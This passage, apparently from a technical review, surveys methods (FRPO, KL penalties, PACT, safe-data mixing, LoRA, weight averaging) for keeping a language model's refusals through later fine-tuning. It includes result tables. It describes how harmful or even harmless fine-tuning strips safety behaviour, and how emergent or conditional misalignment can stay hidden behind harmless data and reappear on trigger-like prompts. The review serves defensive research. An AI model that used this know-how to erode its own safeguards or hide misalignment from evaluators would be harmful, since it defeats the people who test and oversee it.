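Sabbaghi and colleagues safety-trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, once with FRPO and once with GRPO. They tuned β to keep every model about 0.1 per token from its reference, so FRPO did not benefit from moving further away. They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca or GSM8K for one epoch and averaged the results of three runs.

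On both datasets, the FRPO models refused more often than the GRPO models and gave less harmful answers. Early in fine-tuning on Alpaca, the GRPO models had the higher safety reward because GRPO optimizes the average, but they fell behind as the distance grew. On GSM8K, FRPO's advantage was larger for Mistral than for Qwen, but Mistral's safety also fell more sharply, so FRPO slowed the decline without stopping it. The paper charts these results but doesn't state the size of the gaps.

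FRPO did not preserve safety by preventing learning. The table gives Mistral's scores before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Test | GRPO before | GRPO after | FRPO before | FRPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 48.4 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 56.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 54.9 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 34.4 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.3 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 24.4 |

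This control matters because some rival defences block learning. A Llama-3 model trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks (TAR) fitted Alpaca less well and lost most of its helpfulness when fine-tuned on GSM8K, so its low harmfulness score on GSM8K is weak evidence that the defence works. Another Llama-3 model, trained to turn harmful answers into incoherent text, stayed safer than the FRPO model after fine-tuning on GSM8K but refused less often than it after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

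FRPO's advantage was less clear when the later training was RL. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained the Mistral models with GRPO on 15,000 prompts, rewarding helpfulness. Answers grew longer, including those to harmful requests, and safety fell in every model. A smaller τ preserved more safety but gave slightly less helpfulness.

They also added SAM to GRPO. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, this combination kept more of the safety reward than GRPO alone but less than FRPO. They attribute the shortfall to SAM guarding against many weight changes that don't affect the model's answers. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAM, since they ran it at a default radius but chose τ from a range, and they note that SAM is sensitive to the radius. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also uses SAM in RL, but to improve reasoning, so it doesn't show which method protects refusals better.

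The clearest numbers come from mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with GRPO and with seven values of τ, then fine-tuned each model on 25,000 coding examples. Before the coding stage, all the models scored about 73% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Mathematics training | MATH500 after code training | MBPP+ (code) after code training |
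|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, τ = 10 | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, τ = 4 | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| FRPO, τ = 2 | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, τ = 1 | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| FRPO, τ = 0.5 | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, τ = 0.2 | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| FRPO, τ = 0.1 | 54.6% | 61.7% |

With τ = 2, the model trained with FRPO kept 22 points more mathematics accuracy than the one trained with GRPO and learned to code equally well. The best τ is ten times the value for safety, as the rule predicts, because the reward varied about ten times as much. The dip at τ = 0.5 suggests some noise. The averages cover three runs of the coding stage, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the mathematics training were repeated. The coding stage used LoRA because full fine-tuning caused a substantial drop in mathematics accuracy.

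### Why a weaker KL penalty can help

Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied β during safety training. With a smaller β, the model could move further from its reference, and it kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. They explain that a strong penalty limits the search to a small region around the reference, and that region may contain no flat solution.

Mistral also began with almost no guardrails, so staying close to it had little safety value. A developer might therefore want a fairly small β while teaching refusals and a larger one in later training, when the safe model is the reference.

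Sabbaghi and colleagues considered only values of β that left helpfulness intact and kept the model's answers about as varied as before, so their finding is limited to that range. Some of the benefit could also have come from the model already being safer when fine-tuning began. The finding seems to conflict with the elasticity account, but Ji and colleagues tested that account with unsafe data and Sabbaghi and colleagues used harmless data, so both results could hold.

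### What FRPO does not cover

FRPO prepares a model only for changes within its budget, so training that goes beyond that budget can remove refusals without contradicting the theory. Most customers would reject a model that had moved more than 0.3 per token, because it would have lost much of its general ability, but someone who only wants it to write scam messages might still accept it.

The budget is also an average over prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose this so that a customer's model can change a lot on mathematics and little elsewhere. But a model could average 0.1 per token across all prompts and still move by 10 per token on one prompt in a hundred. If those prompts were all requests for help with fraud, the low average would not reveal the failure.

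The later fine-tuning in these experiments used only ordinary data, and success with harmless data is a poor guide to what happens when models are trained on harmful answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, a form of LoRA that tries to keep updates away from the directions that matter for safety. After harmless fine-tuning with SaLoRA, a 3B Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests, up from 82% before. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 84%, compared with 94–96% for ordinary LoRA.

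## Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning

A developer who runs later fine-tuning, or sells it to customers as a service, chooses the training settings and can add a KL penalty to them. In SFT the penalty is a second term in the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + β × KL

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the example answers, where p is the model's probability for each token, so it falls as the model learns to reproduce the answers. The reference model for the KL term is normally the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. With LoRA, the developer doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching off the LoRA addition restores the original.

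### The best model at a given β

Take one position in an answer. Let d(v) be the share of the training data that continues with token v, p_ref(v) the reference model's probability for v, and p(v) the probability under the model in training. If the penalty is KL(p_ref‖p), the loss at that position is

−Σ [d(v) + β p_ref(v)] ln p(v) + a constant

and it is lowest when

p(v) = [d(v) + β p_ref(v)] / (1 + β)

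The optimum is a weighted average of the data distribution and the reference model, whereas in RL it is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. The reference model gets 9% of the weight at β = 0.1, 50% at β = 1 and 91% at β = 10.

Suppose a customer's data include requests for the bank scam message, with answers that all begin "Sure", and the reference model begins that way 2% of the time. Plain SFT would push this rate towards 100%. With the KL penalty, the optimal rate is 91% at β = 0.1, 51% at β = 1 and 11% at β = 10, so a weak penalty does little when the data contain explicit examples of compliance. A short training run may end before the model reaches the optimum.

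The same β may mean something different in another paper. Some scripts measure KL in the opposite direction, for which there is no equally simple formula. Scripts can also differ in whether they sum or average each term over the tokens. If a script averages the cross-entropy over a 50-token answer but sums the KL, a β of 0.1 acts like a β of 5 in a script that averages both.

### Which text the penalty covers

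Practitioners usually compute the KL on the new task's data. As in RL, a penalty computed only on mathematics problems doesn't measure changes in refusals, and it protects refusals only indirectly, through the weights they share with mathematics answers. KL on the new task predicted forgetting well in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and only moderately in those by Chen and colleagues.

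The developer can instead compute the KL on a separate set of safety examples, as *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does. Training on an ordinary refusal example only raises the probability of the tokens in one written refusal. The KL compares the trained model's probabilities with the safe model's for every possible next token, so it also captures which continuations the safe model assigns low probability, and how low.

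The problem remains even if the customer's own data contains harmful requests. During SFT, both models predict each token from the example answer up to that point. If that answer starts "Sure, here is the message", the reference model is already partway through a harmful reply. Because its safety behaviour depends largely on the opening tokens, it may then assign more probability to continuing than to refusing, and the penalty would pull the model in training the same way.

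### Emergent misalignment with and without the penalty

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty as a defense that a fine-tuning service could apply to its customers' runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA for one epoch on four harmful datasets of 5,400 examples each. One contained code with hidden security flaws, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They computed the KL on the same data, with β = 0.1.

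They then asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. Its last column is for training with 5% extra safe data and no KL penalty.

| Model | Training data | Plain SFT | KL penalty | Selected safe data |
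|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| 7B | Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 0.79% |
| 7B | Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 1.48% |
| 7B | Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 1.26% |
| 32B | Code | 4.18% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| 32B | Legal | 40.83% | 5.83% | 4.01% |
| 32B | Medical | 35.42% | 2.50% | 7.89% |
| 32B | Security | 40.83% | 2.92% | 5.68% |

The penalty removed at least 85% of the misalignment in every case. The reduction did not come from making more answers incoherent, which would have excluded them from the misalignment count. On legal data, the share of incoherent answers from the 7B model fell from 22.67% to 2.25%.

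Each figure comes from a single training run. The paper gives two results for the 7B model on legal data at β = 0.1, 2.21% and 2.96%, so differences of about a percentage point between methods mean little. The drop from 25% is far too large to be explained by noise of that size. More seriously, these questions contain no harmful request, so a model could do well on them and still write the scam message when asked.

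### What the penalty stops a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the penalty also blocks harmless learning by building an arithmetic task with redefined symbols. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add. After plain SFT, the model got 30% to 38% of answers right on the three redefined versions. With the penalty, it got 0% to 1%, the same as before training. On ordinary arithmetic, the penalized model scored 48%, against 37% for plain SFT. A developer who tested only a familiar task would therefore have missed the failure.

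The size of that failure is puzzling, because at β = 0.1 the weighted-average formula leaves 91% of the weight on the data, which should be enough for the model to learn at least some of the new rules. Perhaps the training script summed the KL in a way that made the penalty effectively stronger than 0.1, or perhaps one epoch was too short to get near the optimum.

A more realistic task gave the opposite result. The model started at 0% on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and reached 41.6% with plain SFT and 44.6% with the penalty. Five repeats of plain SFT had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so the gain is probably real, though the paper reports no repeats of the KL run. One plausible reason for the difference is that the reference model is weak in Faroese but assigns a very high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2. The penalty hinders learning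 most where the new task contradicts the reference model's high-probability answers.

Kaczér and colleagues also varied β. The next table shows the 7B model's misaligned answers to the general questions and to held-out questions from the training domain.

| β | Code, general | Code, in domain | Legal, general | Legal, in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01% | 51.60% | 25.29% | 22.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 23.50% | 22.10% |
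| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 18.38% | 19.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 2.96% | 9.20% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.04% | 0.63% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 5.68% | 0.17% | 0.07% |

For code, β = 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and left the trained behaviour almost unchanged. No value tested did that for legal advice, where both fell together. Kaczér and colleagues use the in-domain figure to measure learning, so they count its fall as a drawback. It is a reasonable proxy, but a service provider is unlikely to object if a model fails to learn bad legal advice. The results on redefined arithmetic are clearer evidence that the penalty does harm.

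### Penalizing internal activity instead

A related penalty is based on the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, taken at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect in the 7B tests. On legal data, general misalignment was 26.75% with the penalty and 25.29% with plain SFT. On code, it was 3.64% with the penalty and 4.01% with plain SFT.

The KL penalty may have been too weak to restrain anything, so the result may not be a fair test of the idea. Kaczér and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1, and the outcome barely changed across that range. The penalty didn't slow learning either.

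It also treated all activity alike. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) first identifies a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour, then penalizes only increases in their activity. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six fine-tuning domains with no loss on the target task. Misalignment came back under prolonged fine-tuning, and the paper's evidence suggests that it did so through other features or layers.

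### Mixing in safe data

The method that Kaczér and colleagues rate best overall changes the training data rather than the loss. They mixed harmless questions and answers from a public dataset, WildGuardMix, into the harmful training data. With 5% chosen at random, general misalignment fell to 2.33% in the 7B model trained on legal data. Larger random samples lowered it further but made the answers less coherent. At 20%, a third of the answers to the general questions were incoherent.

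Choosing the examples fixed most of this. For each candidate they computed

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model

with a small constant added to the denominator to stop very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the aligned model and not to misaligned ones. The misaligned models came from the other datasets, never the one under test. Many top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model incoherent on ordinary questions, so the final version filters them out.

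In the 7B model, mixing in this selected data at 5% reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average, and the model learned redefined arithmetic about as well as with plain SFT. At 32B, however, the KL penalty did better on three of the four datasets. Raising the selected data to 50% brought misalignment below 0.5% on all four, but required 50% more training. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that selecting the data takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred 7B fine-tuning runs.

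They also tried two methods that supply the bad behaviour during training so that the model has less need to learn it. One adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity, and the other adds a system prompt telling the model to be evil. Adding the direction reduced misalignment in the 7B model by 96.6%, slightly more than the selected data did. But in RL on GSM8K with a 3B model, it cut accuracy from 90.7% to 66.0% or lower. The evil prompt worked much better at 32B than at 7B.

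Mixing harmless data into training may partly hide misalignment rather than remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. The models had apparently learned to misbehave on prompts that resembled the insecure code data. In models first trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 harmless examples didn't fully remove this behaviour either.

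Kaczér and colleagues' mixtures contained an even larger share of harmful data. They asked each question in three formats, which might catch some hidden misalignment, but they report only the average. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, so it could have the same weakness.

### Penalizing only the tokens that matter for refusals

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* that a weak penalty on every token can let the model lose its confidence in the words that start a refusal, while a strong one can keep it from learning the task. Their method, PACT, penalizes changes only on the words that start a refusal.

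To find these tokens, they gave harmful requests to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and compared its token probabilities with the pretrained version's at each step of its answers. The 50 tokens with the largest average increase included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the pretrained model cut its ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens gave an ASR of 35.0%. Banning the 50 tokens raised ASR only to 41.5%, so refusals often don't require them.

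PACT also changes the reference model's input. At each position, it blends two sets of reference probabilities, one computed from the request and the answer so far, and the other from the answer so far alone. This is meant to keep a harmful request from weakening the reference model's preference for refusing. The weights depend on how spread out the model's probabilities are over the safety tokens. At the start of an answer, the paper's formula gives the answer-only probabilities between 27% and 73% of the weight.

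Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table shows the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests after training on 4,500 examples of sorting news by topic and 500 harmful examples.

| Training | News accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 89.9% | 83.7% | 52.0% | 95.0% |
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
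| KL on safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| With more weight on important tokens | 89.2% | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| With answer-only reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| With that reference fading along the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

The largest improvement came from the answer-only reference, although the paper's title refers to the choice of tokens. The table has no run that combines that reference with a penalty on all tokens, so it's unclear how much the token selection adds. The final step, fading, made two of the three ASRs slightly worse.

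PACT also worked on other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples, had a HarmBench ASR of 0% with PACT and 87% with plain SFT, at about the same accuracy. PACT improved safety much less when the training data was purely harmless news. Plain SFT raised the HarmBench ASR from 7% to 8%, while PACT lowered it to 6% but reduced accuracy by 2.3 points.

Adding safe data worked poorly in the same setting. With Llama and the news data, 500 added safe examples left the HarmBench ASR at 84.5%, against 1% for PACT. This is hard to reconcile with the success of selected safe data in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, but they measured something different and chose their examples more carefully. The method from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, which computes its KL on safety examples, reached 9% with similar accuracy and did slightly better than PACT on StrongREJECT.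 Covering harmful requests directly therefore looks like a serious alternative to repairing the reference signal on the customer's data.

PACT took 1.6 times as long to train as plain SFT and used 1.8 times the memory.

### A penalty that fades during training

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a paper published in Nature in 2026, a "teacher" model that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to favour owls too. This happened only when the two models had the same base model or ones that behaved alike. Broad misalignment could pass between models in the same way, which matters for safety because no filter on the text would catch it.

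Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to block the transfer with a KL penalty that starts strong and fades. They trained for three epochs. If t is the fraction of training completed, the strength is

β = 1 while t ≤ 1/3, then β = 1.5 × (1 − t)

which gives 0.5 at the end of the second epoch and zero at the end of the third. They tested five models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, with teachers that favoured particular animals and wrote either numbers or solutions to GSM8K problems.

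With the mathematics data, plain SFT raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 points, and the fading penalty cut that increase to 0.9. The gain in GSM8K accuracy was nearly the same, 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. The exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose gain was about 7 points smaller with the penalty.

In another test, Yanagisawa and colleagues compared schedules. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a teacher's French solutions to problems, then asked it questions in English.

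| Schedule for β | Answers in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| One full epoch, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Early penalties performed best, mainly because they left the model time to learn the mathematics. A penalty that rose from zero suppressed the French just as well. The French column is an average over all of training, so it puts the last-epoch schedule at a disadvantage, because that schedule applies no penalty for the first two epochs. The average could also make an early schedule look better than it was if French returned near the end.

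Early stopping, which *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports can prevent most emergent misalignment, did not prevent the animal preferences.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to refusals. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment subliminally but could not do so reliably, so they have no results on safety traits. The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank sets the size of the added matrices) and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Yanagisawa and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so the same objection applies to their work, though less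 to their French result, because the French was visible in the data.

Fading the KL penalty to near zero is also risky when the data are harmful, because the last stretch of training then has almost no penalty. Kaczér and colleagues describe the penalty as a fragile defence against emergent misalignment, since the misalignment can return after brief training without it.

### Six training objectives compared

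*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with a KL penalty against plain SFT and four other methods, all trained on harmless data. Of those four, DPO and ORPO learn from pairs of better and worse answers, one adds a control token to the training prompts, and one adds an instruction to misbehave. The main tests used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens in four subject areas.

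According to the paper's abstract, KL regularization and ORPO substantially limit both vulnerability to attack and "persona drift", a shift towards traits such as narcissism. The KL models did show virtually no drift at any amount of training, but the attack results are not clear. Averaged over five jailbreak prompts and all amounts of training on GSM8K, the KL models had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the six, 11.5% ± 1.6, compared with 8.5% ± 1.2 for plain SFT and 6.8% ± 1.0 for ORPO. In the other three subjects, the KL models and plain SFT were within a percentage point of each other. The abstract's claim is based on how ASR grew in the longest runs, which an average over all runs can hide.

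The β was only 0.001, which would give the reference model 0.1% of the weight in the weighted-average formula. With so little weight, weak protection is expected, but the absence of drift is surprising. The formula is only a rough guide here because the paper measures KL in the other direction. The printed loss also subtracts the penalty instead of adding it, which would reward moving away from the reference, but this is probably a misprint. ORPO's lead also needs a caveat, because its pairs included unsafe answers marked as worse, which gave it safety information that plain SFT and the KL penalty lacked.

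### Choosing β, the text and the schedule

The useful range of β can be narrow. With Kaczér and colleagues' legal data, β = 0.03 left most of the misalignment and β = 0.3 stopped nearly all learning, so a sweep that increases β by a factor of ten each time could miss the useful range. A factor of about three is safer, and the developer should repeat the sweep when the data or the training script changes.

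When β is too high, the task score stays near its starting value or can even fall below it. In RL on GSM8K, Kaczér and colleagues' 3B model scored 66.3% before training, 87.7% after training with β = 0.1 and 61.3% with β = 1. Familiar tasks may not reveal this problem, so the check should include something the reference model gets confidently wrong. When β is too low, the model learns as well as with plain SFT but loses its safety behaviour about as fast. The loss may show first in the opening words of its replies. Qi and colleagues measured KL token by token on harmful test requests and found that the first few tokens had shifted markedly after a few steps of harmful fine-tuning.

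The choice of text used to compute the KL probably affects refusals more than fine adjustments to β do. A developer who wants the model to keep refusing the scam message should compute at least part of the KL on harmful requests, with the safe model's own refusals as the answers. The penalty can then be weaker on the mathematics text, where the model has to change.

The penalty schedule depends on how much the developer trusts the data. If the data is known to be harmless, the developer can start with a strong penalty and then reduce it, which leaves the model more room to learn. Keeping the penalty on until the end is safer when the data comes from a stranger. If someone else will train the model afterwards, the developer can briefly fine-tune a copy without the penalty and rerun the safety tests.

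## Limiting how far the weights move

A developer can limit how far a model's weights move instead of how much its answers change. Many developers do this without intending to, through their choice of learning rate or batch size, or by using LoRA. How well these limits protect refusals depends on whether the damage comes from how far the weights move or from the direction they move in.

### What the ordinary settings do

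AdamW divides gradients by their typical size, so one step rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate, η. Over T steps, a weight can move by about ηT if every step goes in the same direction, but only by about η√T if the directions are random.

Kim and colleagues' default settings were a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch of 16 examples, split between two processors. One pass over Dolly then takes about 900 steps, and the formulas give a movement of between 0.0006 and 0.018 per weight. With batches of 256 examples, a pass takes only 56 steps and the range falls to between 0.00015 and 0.0011. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update, has almost the same effect as a larger batch.

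Gradient clipping scales down any gradient that is too large, which caps the size of each step under plain gradient descent. The effect is weaker under AdamW, which divides by the gradient's typical size and so cancels any shrinkage that applies equally to every gradient. Clipping then mostly limits the effect of the occasional batch with an unusually large gradient.

LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move. At rank 8, it trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix instead of all 16.8 million. A low-rank update can still be large, although Kim and colleagues describe LoRA as a constraint on the size of updates.

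An L2 penalty towards the starting weights adds (c/2) × (distance moved)² to the loss, where c is the penalty's strength. It pulls each weight back in proportion to how far that weight has moved. As with ordinary L2 regularization, AdamW's rescaling makes the pull weakest on the weights with the largest gradients from the new data.

### Six ways to fine-tune one model

Kim and colleagues compared these limits on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on Dolly. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 520 plain harmful requests from AdvBench and on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. It also shows scores on harmless prompts and MT-Bench, where higher is better. A dash marks a missing result.

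| Training | ASR | Disguised requests | Harmless prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48 | 4.46 |
| L2 penalty | 14.42% | – | – | 3.81 |
| Gradient clipping | 9.62% | 50.00% | 73.33 | – |
| Tuned settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76 | 4.89 |
| LoRA | 3.72% | 44.40% | 73.33 | – |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 37.25% | 80.00 | 4.33 |

The L2 penalty's effect is within sampling error. The percentages correspond to 75 successful requests with the penalty and 83 without it, a difference of 1.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. On Alpaca, the attack success rate was 18.46% with or without the penalty. MT-Bench scores were lower with the penalty on both datasets, so a stronger penalty looks unpromising, although the paper doesn't report the strength used.

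Tuned settings, LoRA and averaging all did clearly better than the default, but the ranking among the three means little. They differ by only about ten of the 520 requests, and Fraser and colleagues found that even trivial changes to a fine-tuning set-up can shift measured safety. The LoRA figure may also be a misprint, since no whole number out of 520 gives 3.72%.

Results on plain requests also make these methods look better than they are. Even with averaging, more than a third of the disguised requests succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) also relies on matching keywords to identify refusals. One keyword is "illegal", so a scam message that warned of "illegal activity on your account" would count as a refusal.

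The default settings did more damage to two other models. Tuning lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 63.46% to 13.27%, and that of a 3B Phi-3 model from 49.04% to 18.27%. Averaging brought the rates to 3.08% and 1.54%. Tuning evidently helps a good deal, but more than one in ten harmful requests can still succeed after it.

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama on ten examples designed to make it absolutely obedient. The attack success rate was 45.77% with default settings and zero with either tuned settings or averaging. With only ten examples, though, a gentle setting may hardly have changed the model.

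Kim and colleagues found some evidence that distance matters in general, since models whose weights had moved further tended to have a higher ASR. They also added random noise to the original weights, as in the safety-basin experiments, and refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004. One pass over Dolly probably moves most weights by less than that, because few of them will be pushed in the same direction at all 900 steps. If so, fine-tuning damages safety behaviour over a shorter distance than noise does, and the direction of movement must matter too.

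### What weight averaging keeps

The averaging result is the best in the table and the hardest to explain. The paper's formula keeps a running average alongside the model in training:

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × latest weights

Kim and colleagues say that the averaged weights retain safety information from the original model. But the 2.70% result used m = 0.25 (the paper's η), so the original weights' share of the average after t steps is 0.25ᵗ, about one in a million after ten steps. The averaged weights trail the latest weights by only a third of a step, so they should behave almost exactly like the ordinary fine-tuned model, with an ASR near 16%.

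Two more of their results don't fit the formula. With m = 0.01, the average is 99% the latest weights, yet ASR fell to 10.19%. Updating the average every ten steps instead of every step should keep older weights in it for longer, but ASR rose from 2.70% to 12.69%.

The software may have done something else. If it copied the average back into the model after every step, the effect would be the same as lowering the learning rate by 25%, which seems too small a change to explain the result. If it mixed in the original weights, every merge would cut the model's distance from them by the fraction m. That distance would then level off at how far the model moves in k(1 − m)/m steps, where k is the number of steps between merges.

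| m | Steps between merges | Limit on movement, in steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 2.70% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 15 | 12.12% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 30 | 12.69% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 10.19% |
| No averaging | – | None | 15.96% |

This fits the ASRs fairly well, as the one reversal is within sampling error. But a model whose weights could move only as far as three steps would take them would learn almost nothing from Dolly, and its MT-Bench score should be close to the original model's. Kim and colleagues don't report that score, so we can't check this. They also don't specify in the appendix which version they ran, or link to any code in the paper. The low ASR may well be real, but a developer who implements the printed formula shouldn't expect to reproduce it.

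A single merge after training is easier to understand, because a model that is half original weights and half fine-tuned weights has moved half as far. Kim and colleagues also tried this, and appear to mean that ASR fell below 3% with little change in general ability. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging reduces the loss of safety across several tasks and models, without any safety data. The developer can also choose the share of the original weights after training, by testing a few values.

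### LoRA's mixed record

LoRA's good result on Llama-2 does not carry over to every model. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then had another model grade their answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
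| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |

In fine-tuning on harmless data, LoRA preserved most of Llama's safety but did little for Qwen's. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the LoRA models were more harmful than the fully fine-tuned ones. Restricting the directions in which the weights can move evidently doesn't protect safety when the permitted directions are enough to learn the harmful behaviour.

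Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues examined LoRA more broadly in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, at rank 16 or 64, adapting either all the linear layers or only two kinds of attention matrix. They tested each model on 1,840 harmful prompts after each of five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, and both 8B models finished close to their starting level of harmfulness. The main results average over rank and layers, so they don't show which combination protects refusals best.

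Some of the apparent damage came from the way safety was measured. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B answered many safety prompts with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. It rated 48.7% of the most accurate checkpoint's replies unsafe, compared with 27.0% before training. After training on GSM8K, where answers are full sentences, the same model's unsafe share fell to 8.5%.

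The choice of safety test could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests with plainly harmful intent.

### Anchoring to an alignment direction

If direction matters, a limit could block movement only in the dangerous directions. Kim and colleagues tested one such method, A-GEM, which alters any update that would raise the loss on a set of safety examples. On Dolly, A-GEM and the L2 penalty both scored 3.81 on MT-Bench, but the ASR was 0.58% with A-GEM and 14.42% with the L2 penalty.

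A-GEM needs safety data. Other methods take their direction from the difference in weights between the released pretrained and aligned models, which reflects everything that alignment training changed. After fine-tuning, Safe LoRA (2024) projects parts of the LoRA addition onto directions taken from this difference.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the projection can reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, their most accurate LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5%, and 6.9% of its answers to harmful prompts were judged harmful. The safest Safe LoRA version lowered the share of harmful answers to 2.5% but scored only 49.7%. The most accurate Safe LoRA version was a much better compromise, scoring 67.8% with 3.2% of answers judged harmful. When Qwen3-8B was trained on science questions, however, Safe LoRA made it both less accurate and more harmful.

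Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the limit during training instead:

loss = task loss + μ × (movement off the alignment direction)²

The method doesn't penalize movement along the alignment direction, and μ sets how strongly it penalizes any other movement. The case for this rests on a test of three models, in which the weights could move 13 to 67 times farther along the alignment direction than along a direction learned from harmful data before safety failed.

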